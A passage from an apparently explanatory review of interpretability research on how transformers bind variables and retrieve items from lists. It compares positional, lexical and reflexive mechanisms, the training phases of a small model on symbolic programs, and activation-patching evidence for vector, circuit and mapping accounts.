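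The models also differ in their training data and size, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three models with 665 million parameters that other researchers had trained in the same way. The standard model gave 0.30 positional answers for every lexical or reflexive one. This ratio was 0.40 in the model that limited half of its layers to the nearest 128 tokens, and 0.14 in a hybrid that also removed the position encoding from the other layers. The contrast remained after further training on longer texts. A linear probe identified an item's place in the list with 83% accuracy in the hybrid and 95% in the standard model, and it identified the associated object almost perfectly in both. The hybrid may therefore use position less because it represents position less clearly.

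The experiment also limits the general claim about standard models. On the one task tested, the lexical mechanism produced 57% of the small standard model's answers and the positional mechanism only 18%. The balance between the mechanisms therefore depends on the design, the task and probably the model's size.

The balance between content and position may affect what models do well. On long texts with several numbers, the hybrid was much better than the standard model at returning every number that belonged to a given key (81% against 35%). It was worse at picking one number out of four whose keys had two of their four words in common (57% against 85%). Enouen and Galhotra attribute the lower score to the hybrid's greater reliance on content, since similar keys are easy to confuse. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model whose only change was limited attention also did worse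 than the standard one (75%), even though it relied more on position.

### How variable binding develops in training

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 38 million parameters on 17-line programs. A program might contain the lines b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the network then has to give the value of z. It has to follow up to four such steps and ignore other chains of variables.

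The network learned in three phases. At first it learned only that the answer is a digit, and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% as it learned to give the number in the first line, or sometimes the second. This often works because long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, its accuracy rose above 99%, regardless of the answer's position or the chain's length.

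To trace the network's final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain in a source program and swapped activations from that program into the base program. In layers 6 to 9, the new number moved along the chain from one line to the next, and a few attention heads did most of the moving. The same head handled both the second and third steps.

The network also kept part of its earlier shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, the number still went straight to the last token by layer 2, and swapping it there worked over 80% of the time throughout training. The general method took over only when the shortcut would fail, so a test that used only programs with the answer in the first line would have missed the general method.

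Wu and colleagues also found separate subspaces for numbers and variable names. Swapping them gave the predicted result 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for variable names. These results are more convincing because they chose the subspaces with classifiers instead of training them on the outcomes of swaps.

Small networks may not learn the same method as large ones. To complete patterns such as ABA and ABB, Li and Webb's networks stored the two candidate tokens in separate subspaces and rotated those subspaces so that the right token reached the output. Pretrained language models use two further types of attention head for this step, according to earlier research by Yang and others.

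### What the mixture means for vector, circuit and mapping

In all three retrieval mechanisms, the last token holds a vector, attention matches it with something stored earlier, and a circuit retrieves the answer, so the mechanisms don't correspond one-to-one to the three accounts of a concept. The mechanisms differ in what the earlier tokens store, which affects how well each account describes the relation between Tim and ale.

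If the model uses only position, the activations at "Tim" and "ale" each carry the number 4. Neither contains the other item, and the model relates them by matching the numbers, as in the mapping account. With the lexical mechanism, the activation at "ale" also contains "Tim", and with the reflexive mechanism, it contains a pointer back to "Tim". In both cases, one vector identifies both members of the pair, which is closer to the vector account, although the model still needs a match to find that vector.

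The evidence for either account therefore depends on the prompts. With two or three pairs, nearly every pair is at one end of the list, so retrieval by position works well and the relation looks like a match between tags. In the middle of a long list, or in a hybrid model, the same test finds more stored pairs. A researcher who tested only short lists could get a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for a causal model that fails on longer lists.

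The circuit account applies whichever mechanism the network uses, but its details are the least complete. Wu and colleagues report that in 2023 Davies and others traced the retrieval of variables in LLaMA-13B to nine attention heads and one MLP. None of the experiments with lists establishes whether the same heads match positions, names and pointers.

It is also unclear whether the three signals are separate vectors. Gur-Arieh and colleagues swapped the whole activation, so they distinguished the mechanisms by the answers they predict, not by where they sit in the activation. The next step would be to look for a subspace for each signal and swap one at a time. In the example with Tim, swapping only the name signal should produce "jam" more often than swapping everything, unless the base's position and pointer signals keep the answer as "ale".
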